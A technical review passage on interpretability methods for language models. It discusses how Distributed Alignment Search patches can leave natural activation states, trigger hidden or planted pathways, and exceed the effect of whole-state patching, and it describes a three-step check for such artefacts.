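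Departures from the natural states are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but a patch that takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. They also measured real interventions, including Boundless DAS in the Alpaca setting, and found that the patched states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

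A departure is harmless to many claims if the later layers don't use it. For example, the faithful patch in the toy network produces (1, 0, 5), although the first and third neurons are equal on every real input. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, so the mismatch has no effect. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a variable, a patch can give it an unusual size without changing the computation.

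Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that stays inactive on natural inputs. Their example has four inputs and three hidden units with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative values with zero. The network answers A if any unit is active:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75 a + 0.25 b + 0.5 d − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

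The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural states for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. To turn B into A, an experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the result, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B state. The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer changes to A, but only because unit 3 becomes active, which never happens on a natural input. So the successful patch is not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

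Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state back onto the region between the natural A states. In this example, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 becomes inactive, and the network no longer answers A. But the other patched state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), also fails this test, even though it had reached A through unit 1, which natural A inputs use. The midpoint between two natural states may not be natural itself, so a failure after projection doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway.

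A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a context variable rises. In natural states, the network outputs C only when the variable exceeds 1.25. After the patch activates unit 3, it outputs C whenever the variable exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tests only values below 0.75 would see a successful change from B to A and miss that the patch had also lowered the threshold for C.

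Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. If the answer depends on unit 3, that shows an experimenter can control the network, but not that the patched subspace belongs to the mechanism.

### Training the patch to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues try to reduce such departures with an additional loss. For each patch, they find natural states that have the variable values the patched state is supposed to have, and average them. They call the average a counterfactual latent vector. With ĥ for the patched state and c for this vector, the counterfactual latent loss is

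L_CL = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. DAS minimises its usual loss plus ε times L_CL, where ε sets the strength of the constraint.

They applied this to Boundless DAS in the Alpaca experiment. Natural states with exactly the right values were rare in the original data, so they generated a suitable input for each patch. With small values of ε, the patched states moved closer to the natural ones while IIA stayed about the same. High IIA on this task therefore did not require the patched states to differ from natural ones as much as they originally did.

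A second experiment used a modified loss that compares only the learned subspaces and can replace the ordinary DAS loss. A small network was trained to sort points into ten classes, arranged in a two-by-five grid, with 16 further dimensions of noise. The measured distance between patched and natural states fell from 0.032 with the DAS loss to 0.007 with the new one, and IIA was above 99% with both. When the alignment was trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing, the new loss gave a higher IIA. Across 30 training runs, distance from natural states explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the new group.

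This is a practical reason to keep patches close to natural states, but it comes from a very simple task. Grant and colleagues also stress that a smaller departure doesn't rule out hidden pathways. In the toy network, the counterfactual latent vector for the patch from 5 into 1 is (5, 0, 5). The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1), at a distance of 4.9, and the faithful patch along h3 gives (1, 0, 5), at a distance of 4. The original loss is therefore lower for h3 than for the illusory direction, but it also penalises the h3 patch's harmless departure. It would be lowest for the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, which reproduces the source state exactly.

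The modified loss would not exclude the illusory direction, because it compares only the value along the learned direction, which the patch has already set to the source's value. We can detect the unnatural value of h2 only by examining the state along other directions.

### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Distance from the nearest natural state can even favour the wrong patch. In the toy network, the illusory state (3, 2, 1) is 2.4 away from the nearest natural state, (2, 0, 2), while the faithful state (1, 0, 5) is 2.8 away from the nearest one, (3, 0, 3). In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found something similar in language models. They had added hidden pathways to the models so that they would know which patches used them.

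Liu and Chen added 24 artificial units to a later layer in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The units were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, but they became active when a patch pushed the state beyond its usual range. To test whether a successful patch had depended on the units, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

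They then trained DAS on the modified models. The table shows the percentage of successful patches in which the planted units supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer. The ranges cover three ways of planting the units.

| Model | Choosing "he" or "she" | Choosing "is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
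| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

These numbers show that DAS will often use a hidden pathway if it is easier to use than the network's own mechanism. They don't show how often such pathways occur in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen designed the units to have a strong effect.

Measures of distance at the patched site identified these cases poorly. On the pronoun task, two common measures did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Patches that succeeded through the planted units tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to activate a planted unit, while the network's own mechanism may need a larger one.

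Their alternative test reruns the patched model while keeping each MLP neuron after the patch within the range it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer. If much of the preference for the new answer disappears, the patch relied on unusual activity. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing the combination with similar natural states helped in some models and tasks, but not all.

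Such a test can also be part of the search. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later MLP layers while training DAS. The penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while lowering the overall success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It worked because DAS could find the genuine signal instead. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carried that signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted units.

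In the unmodified models, ordinary DAS showed little sign of the problem, with at most 0.8% of its successes depending heavily on later neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the search had to avoid both the ordinary DAS direction and the direction of greatest variation. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes then depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. These are only suspected cases, because nobody planted a pathway that could confirm them.

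The low rate is evidence against pathways that push individual neurons to extremes. The same measure caught 80–94% of the wrong successes on planted pathways of that kind, but at most 2.6% on planted pathways that used unusual combinations of activations. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention, as the disputed direction in GPT-2 does. All the patches were in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended running DAS, so the result provides little evidence about searches inside an MLP.

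## Comparing the learned part with the whole state

A learned patch that changes the output more than whole-state patching can be a warning sign, because whole-state patching replaces everything at a site, including any part that a search might select. Arora and colleagues call whole-state patching "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested". In their published scores, DAS usually has the larger effect, although it replaces the value along only one direction. In one task, a model with 14 million parameters has to choose between "ever" and "never". Whole-state patching scored 0.10 and DAS scored 5.50, which means they multiplied the odds of the source's answer by about 1.1 and 245. This model gives the right answer only 38% of the time, so it probably had little mechanism for DAS to find.

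Tanyel and Ayvaz investigate where such an excess comes from. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed on the source. They measure each effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's, then divide it by the total effect, which is the change from replacing the whole input.

Patching the whole final state (the state after the last layer at the last token) has exactly the total effect. So does patching the states at all tokens in one layer together, because all later computation depends only on those states. At other sites, researchers have to measure the effect, and it can be larger than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, replacing the states at the adjective and the verb of a film review had about 1.2 times the total effect in two layers.

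### Why a part can exceed the whole

If a patch changes the state only slightly, the output responds roughly in proportion, and the effect is easy to calculate. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient, which lists how strongly the log odds respond to each neuron. To first order, which means ignoring curvature,

effect of the whole state = w·Δ

effect of a direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

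The patch along d moves the state by a distance of d·Δ, and each unit of that movement changes the log odds by w·d. Now take a full set of directions at right angles to one another, as many as the state has dimensions. The movements along all of them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

(w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (w·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + … = w·Δ

A direction's effect therefore exceeds the whole state's exactly when the remaining directions have a negative total effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this for subspaces of any size and for averages over many pairs, with proofs checked by computer. The result doesn't depend on how the direction was found or what it represents.

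Their example has two neurons. The input changes only the first, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds equally to both, so w = (1, 1).

| What the experimenter patches | Change of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0), along which the input changes the state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71), to which the output responds most | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Direction (0.92, 0.38), halfway between these two | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
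| The remainder, (−0.38, 0.92) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction with the largest effect outperforms the direction that carries the variable because it also raises the second neuron by 0.354, which the input never does. The remainder has a negative effect only because it lowers that neuron by the same amount, not because it is a separate mechanism that works against the answer.

For any single pair, the best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. If θ is the angle between them, its effect is

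largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 when the two point the same way, 1.21 when they are 45° apart and 1.5 at 60°. As the angle approaches 90°, the ratio grows without limit, because the whole state's effect goes to zero while the best direction's effect does not. At exactly 90°, the best direction can have the form of the illusory direction that Makelov and colleagues described.

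The angle is large in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median of 79.7° at the final state in tasks with two possible answers, so most of the difference between two states does not affect the choice between the answers. At that angle, intervening on the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of intervening on the whole state.

The formula also applies to an average over many pairs if the output always responds along the same direction, as it nearly does when every pair has the same two answers. With many different answers, a single direction may not work for every pair. If one pair changes only the first neuron and its answer depends only on that neuron, and another pair does the same with the second neuron, no direction can have more than half the average effect of the whole state. The same limitation applies in the IOI task with twenty names, where a single DAS direction had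 only about 0.2 times the total effect, but DAS with 16 dimensions exceeded the total effect in every model. A researcher who finds no excess with one direction should therefore check again at the rank the study uses.

### What the loss rewards

The network determines the range of effects that a direction can have, and the training loss determines where in that range the search ends. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger effects, even when they exceed the total effect. To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss and kept the same network, pairs and random starting directions. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks from six published sources, including CausalGym, RAVEL and IOI.

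They first trained single directions at the final state, where the effect of whole-state patching is known exactly.

| Loss | When it is lowest | Typical effect, as a multiple of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The source's answer is certain | 1.64–3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (CDAS) | The output distribution matches the source's | 0.91–1.06 |
| Squared error | The effect on each pair equals that pair's total effect | Within 3% of 1 |

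The ranges give the lowest and highest of the models' medians, and the 3% is a median over all cases, where a case is one task in one model. In 1,124 cases, a separate search found a direction whose effect clearly exceeded the total effect, which shows that an excess was possible. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of them. Longer training made little difference, so the excess doesn't come from stopping too early. The excess also remained on new inputs.

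The exceptions also support this explanation. Of the 28 cases without a clear excess, 27 came from sentences in which the base's answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of less than 1%. Making "ever" even less likely would have produced most of the largest possible effect. But this changes the log odds a great deal while hardly affecting cross-entropy, so it would have done little to improve the search's objective.

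Researchers can estimate the possible excess before training anything, using only the average gradient and the average change in the state between the two kinds of input. In tasks with two answers, the angle between these typically predicted the largest effect of any direction to within 2–6%. The possible excess is greater in larger models. From the smallest to the largest of three models in each of the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest possible effect grew by 24–41%, and the effect of DAS grew by 16–29%.

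The prediction failed mainly in Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large logits before producing its output. In 47 of the model's 71 tasks, some direction exceeded the predicted maximum, but none did after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the compression. The formula assumes that the output responds proportionally, and the compression breaks that proportionality at the last step.

### Sites inside the network

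Patching the whole state at a single token in an earlier layer may have little effect simply because the same information is also available at another token. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured each site in its "best context". They patched the site alone, then together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and calculated how much the site added to the effect of patching the other part alone. They used the larger of the two results.

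The comparison covered 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching of the same site at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 times the total effect. When whole-state patching used its best context, DAS still had a significantly larger effect at 15,998 sites. Summed over all sites, more than half of the effect of DAS was in excess of what whole-state patching produced in its best context. The excess was most common in grammatical tasks, where it occurred at 94–97% of sites, compared with 53–81% in tasks about sentiment, facts and names.

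At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in the context where its effect was largest. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, but one in ten was above 0.43. On a map of DAS effects alone, these sites would look like part of the route from input to output.

Much of the excess inside the network comes from attention. A token to which a head gives very little weight contributes almost nothing to that head's output. Whole-state patching changes this weight only if the head's score for the token depends on something that differs between base and source. A learned direction can mix what differs with whatever would raise the score, even if the two are unrelated in normal operation. Because a softmax function produces the weights, a modest increase in the score can multiply a small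 weight many times. If a token has a weight of 0.01, raising its score by log 100, or about 4.6, increases the weight to roughly 0.5, so the head copies about fifty times as much from that token.

To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch while keeping all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Fixing the weights removed 58% of the summed excess of DAS, but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where only DAS had an effect, it removed 75% of that effect. The share removed was larger for negative polarity (words such as "any" and "ever") and for sentences with a filler and a gap than for subject-verb agreement.

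One example of this uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model should complete with "great" or "terrible". At the verb in layer 10, whole-state patching had 0.09 times the total effect and DAS had 0.86. With the attention weights held fixed, DAS also fell to 0.09. When the source was negative, the direction from one training run made a head at the last word attend more to the verb, but when the source was positive, it reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 times the total effect. If the direction simply carried the reviewer's opinion to the output, it should have worked about equally well in both cases.

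The first-order theory is less accurate here, because an attention weight doesn't respond in proportion to its score. At 4,894 sites, at least one training run exceeded the predicted maximum, and holding attention fixed removed 85% of the effect at those sites. The theory's ranking of sites by their excess was also only moderately accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. The comparison doesn't rely on the theory, since it only requires running the two patches.

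Changing the loss also helps inside the network, but only with the right target. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used squared error with the total effect as the target, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. A single site often transmits only a fraction of the total effect, so this target is often too large for it. When they instead used the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target, most of the excess disappeared.

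This is good evidence that the excess comes from the objective, but the loss still doesn't identify the right direction. In the two-neuron example, two directions 45° apart both have exactly the effect of the whole state, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. The same holds approximately in real models. Outside the IOI tasks, the untrained difference between the two classes' average states had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them, also untrained, had 2.11 times the effect. An excess can therefore occur without training, but training on a loss that rewards larger effects will favor directions that have one.

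### Matching the source's output distribution

Concept Distributed Alignment Search (CDAS), which Yuntai Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the same patch as DAS but a different loss. DAS trains towards a fixed answer, while CDAS trains the patched network to match the probabilities that the network gives to all possible next tokens when it runs on the source. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The loss therefore rises if the patch makes the source's answer more probable than it was in the source run, whereas cross-entropy would fall.

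This mostly works at the final state, where typical effects were 0.91–1.06 times the total effect. Individual cases varied more, from −0.15 to 1.95. The loss compares entire distributions, so the direction that matches them best may not have the right effect on the two answers of interest.

Inside the network, CDAS still produces effects at sites where whole-state patching doesn't. Tanyel and Ayvaz looked at the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect in its best context. At 3,720 of them, CDAS had an effect that whole-state patching could not account for, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. This happens because the training target is the source's final output, not the site's contribution to it. Even if the network never uses a site to choose its answer, the base and source outputs differ, so any direction that pushes one towards the other lowers the loss.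 Nearly all of these effects were smaller than the total effect, so a loss that only discourages overshooting the total effect would not prevent them.

CDAS also has a narrower purpose than DAS. Bao and his colleagues first intended it for finding causal variables, but changed their minds after discussions with reviewers and now describe it as a method for steering a model's output (Bao, 2026, *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering*).

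His example is a multiple-choice question. The base has the choices A, B, C and D, and the right answer is C, the third. The source has the choices E, F, G and H, and the right answer is F, the second. If the experimenter swaps only the position of the right answer, the patched model should choose B. But the model would almost never answer B on the source, because B isn't among the choices, so the source's distribution contains no useful target. DAS doesn't have this problem because the experimenter supplies the label.

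The scores are consistent with this explanation. Bao tested CDAS in Gemma-2 2B and compared it with published results for the other methods. Each score is an IIA percentage averaged over layers.

| Task and variable | CDAS | DAS | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, answer letter | 89 | 95 | 61 |
| Colour questions, position of the answer | 63 | 77 | 44 |
| Science questions, answer letter | 93 | 88 | 63 |
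| Science questions, position of the answer | 42 | 76 | 43 |

CDAS is about as good as DAS for the answer letter, which is also the output. For the position, an intermediate variable, it does worse than DAS on both tasks, and on the science questions it does no better than whole-state patching. So someone testing a hypothesis about an intermediate variable can't avoid an excess simply by switching to CDAS.

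### Two published results

Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same comparison to re-examine CausalGym, in which DAS had the highest average score of seven methods. They divided each published score by the score for whole-state patching on the same task. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, whereas the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740.

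The error in the benchmark's code caused part of the ranking. After correcting it, the authors reran the 19 affected tasks in the five smallest models. The difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the score of whole-state patching, and linear probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS remained at 1.9–3.7. So the difference of means and linear probes, which aren't trained on the patch's effect, nearly matched whole-state patching. Only DAS, which is trained on that effect, scored far higher.

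A higher score could still mean that DAS had found better sites. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole state at the part of the sentence where DAS scored highest in each layer. The effect was about the same as at the best site for whole-state patching. DAS therefore scored higher because it produced larger effects at similar sites, which is no evidence that it locates variables better.

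The excess is clear in the task where a sentence beginning with "No" should continue with "any". Arora and colleagues had concluded from their map of DAS effects that Pythia-1b passes the information from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map, whole-state patching showed that this path was right. Its largest effect was at "No" up to layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at the auxiliary up to layer 8 and at the main verb after that. But in layers 6 to 8, when the network had largely finished using "No", DAS still had 1.1–1.4 times the total effect there, while whole-state patching had at most 0.06 times. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of this DAS effect.

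The other result comes from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), who looked in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* for a single direction in Pythia-1.4b that separates positive from negative film reviews. They scored each direction by the share of the logit difference between the two reviews that patching it restored. DAS scored 109.8%, the difference of means 73.9%, logistic regression 71.1% and a random direction 0.4%. The DAS loss was the logit difference itself, which has no upper limit, so it always rewarded a larger effect.

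According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the code that produced the 109.8% score patches the direction at every token of a layer. Patching the whole state at those tokens would score exactly 100%, so the learned direction appears to have had a larger effect than the whole state. But the test used fewer than thirty prompts, and the excess may have been due to chance. When they ran the code again from three starting points, Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%. Scores for seven models ranged from 79% to 199%, and none was reliably above 100%. Even the uncertainty range for the highest score, from Pythia-410m, included 100% after a correction for the small sample.

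This example is also weak evidence about the loss. The code trained the direction by patching only the adjective and then tested it at every token, so the direction was never trained to exceed 100% at the site where the published score was measured.

The sentiment direction had support beyond that score. Tigges and colleagues found that DAS restored 47% of the logit difference on real film reviews not used in the search, more than any other method. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, different methods found similar directions, and they took this to mean that all of them approximated one true direction. The directions from logistic regression and the difference of means were about 8° apart, but the DAS direction was about 30° from both. If the theory applies there, some of that difference may have strengthened the effect.

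### A check in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching in its best context, with an interval for the uncertainty. At the final state it equals the total effect, so there is nothing to measure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the loss selected, and don't count it as additional evidence about the site.
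3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't cite the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The next table shows the results of the check for the film review and, in the last row, for the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". All effects are multiples of the total effect.

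| Site | DAS | Whole state, best context | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 (doctor) | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" in layer 10 look more important than "sweet" in either layer. Whole-state patching gives the opposite order, and the network passes on about five times as much from "sweet" as from "cherished". The ratio of 0.62 in the first row is not evidence against DAS, since one direction may carry only some of what a site transmits. Fixing attention cannot replace the comparison with the whole state, because in the last row DAS kept most of its effect when attention was fixed, although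 the whole state had almost none.

The check takes little compute. It needs no gradients and at most five patched runs per test pair, plus some extra runs on the training pairs to choose the second part of the sentence. It works for directions from any method, and the paper's published library, OwnEffect, performs it.

Researchers who report only IIA may not notice an excess. Once whole-state patching succeeds on every pair, no learned direction can score higher, however much further it pushes the output. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's data, DAS exceeded the total effect at the final state in 1,103 cases (including a few that narrowly missed the criterion for a possible excess and so are not among the 1,124 discussed above), but its accuracy was significantly higher than whole-state patching's in only 555 of them. Reporting the log odds as well avoids this problem.

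### When a part should exceed the whole

Whole-state patching cannot produce the change that the hypothesis predicts for pairs like those in RAVEL or the price-range task, so it is not a fair reference for them. This problem does not arise in Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, where the predicted answer was always the source's own.

Patching a faithful part of the state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state if another part has an opposing effect. Suppose that one neuron stores whether the subject is plural, and another stores some other property of the noun. Patching in the source values raises both by 1, so Δ = (1, 1). The first change raises the log odds of the plural verb by 2 and the second lowers them by 1, so w = (2, −1). Patching the whole state then has an effect of 1, while patching only the first neuron has an effect of 2. The larger effect is still faithful, because the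 network would respond the same way if only the subject's number changed.

Neither the ratio nor the angle can distinguish this case from an artefact. The angle between w and Δ is 72°, and the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of the whole state. That direction lies only 9° from the first neuron's axis, so a search for the largest effect would do quite well here. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues has the same angle and largest ratio, but there the neuron that both sides consider faithful has exactly the effect of the whole state. The theorem shows that the remainder must have a negative effect, but not whether the network does anything with it.

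Circuit researchers face the same problem. Mueller and colleagues measure the fraction of the full model's logit difference that a circuit reproduces when they replace the activity of everything outside it. This fraction can exceed 1, for instance if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. They therefore use two scores. On the first, higher values are better, which suits researchers looking for the parts that promote a behaviour. The second gets worse with any distance from 1, which suits those who want to explain everything the model does in the task, including what works against the answer. By the same reasoning, an excess is a problem for a claim about how much a site contributes, but not necessarily for a claim about one of several opposing parts.

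We can tell them apart by changing only the target variable. In the two-neuron example, a source that differs only in number gives Δ = (1, 0). The whole state and the first neuron then both have an effect of 2, so the faithful part no longer exceeds the whole.

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran this test on CausalGym's six number-agreement tasks, where the base and source often differ in noun as well as number, such as "senators" and "minister". They built new pairs that differ only in number, such as "senators" and "senator". If the change of noun had been reducing the total effect, the excess should have shrunk. Instead, the typical effect of DAS was 1.20–2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17–2.09 on the original pairs, and it exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This is strong evidence that the change of noun does not explain the excess,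 although a word's plural form might still carry a second feature that changes with its number.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's argument about sites inside the network is weaker. Where whole-state patching has no effect, two parts of the state might be cancelling each other. They reply that later layers receive only the net result, which at these sites is almost exactly zero. That is a good reason not to say that the site changes the answer on these inputs. But it leaves open whether the site contains two real signals that happen to cancel, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with their critics over the same question.

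The check can also miss a site that the network uses. The best context adds only one other part of the sentence, so if the network holds three copies of some information, replacing two of them may change nothing. Each patch covers only the last token of a word or phrase, so it would miss anything the network passes on from earlier tokens. The evidence from inside the network comes almost entirely from single directions in the six smallest models, with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters tested on three grammatical tasks. None of the models had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.
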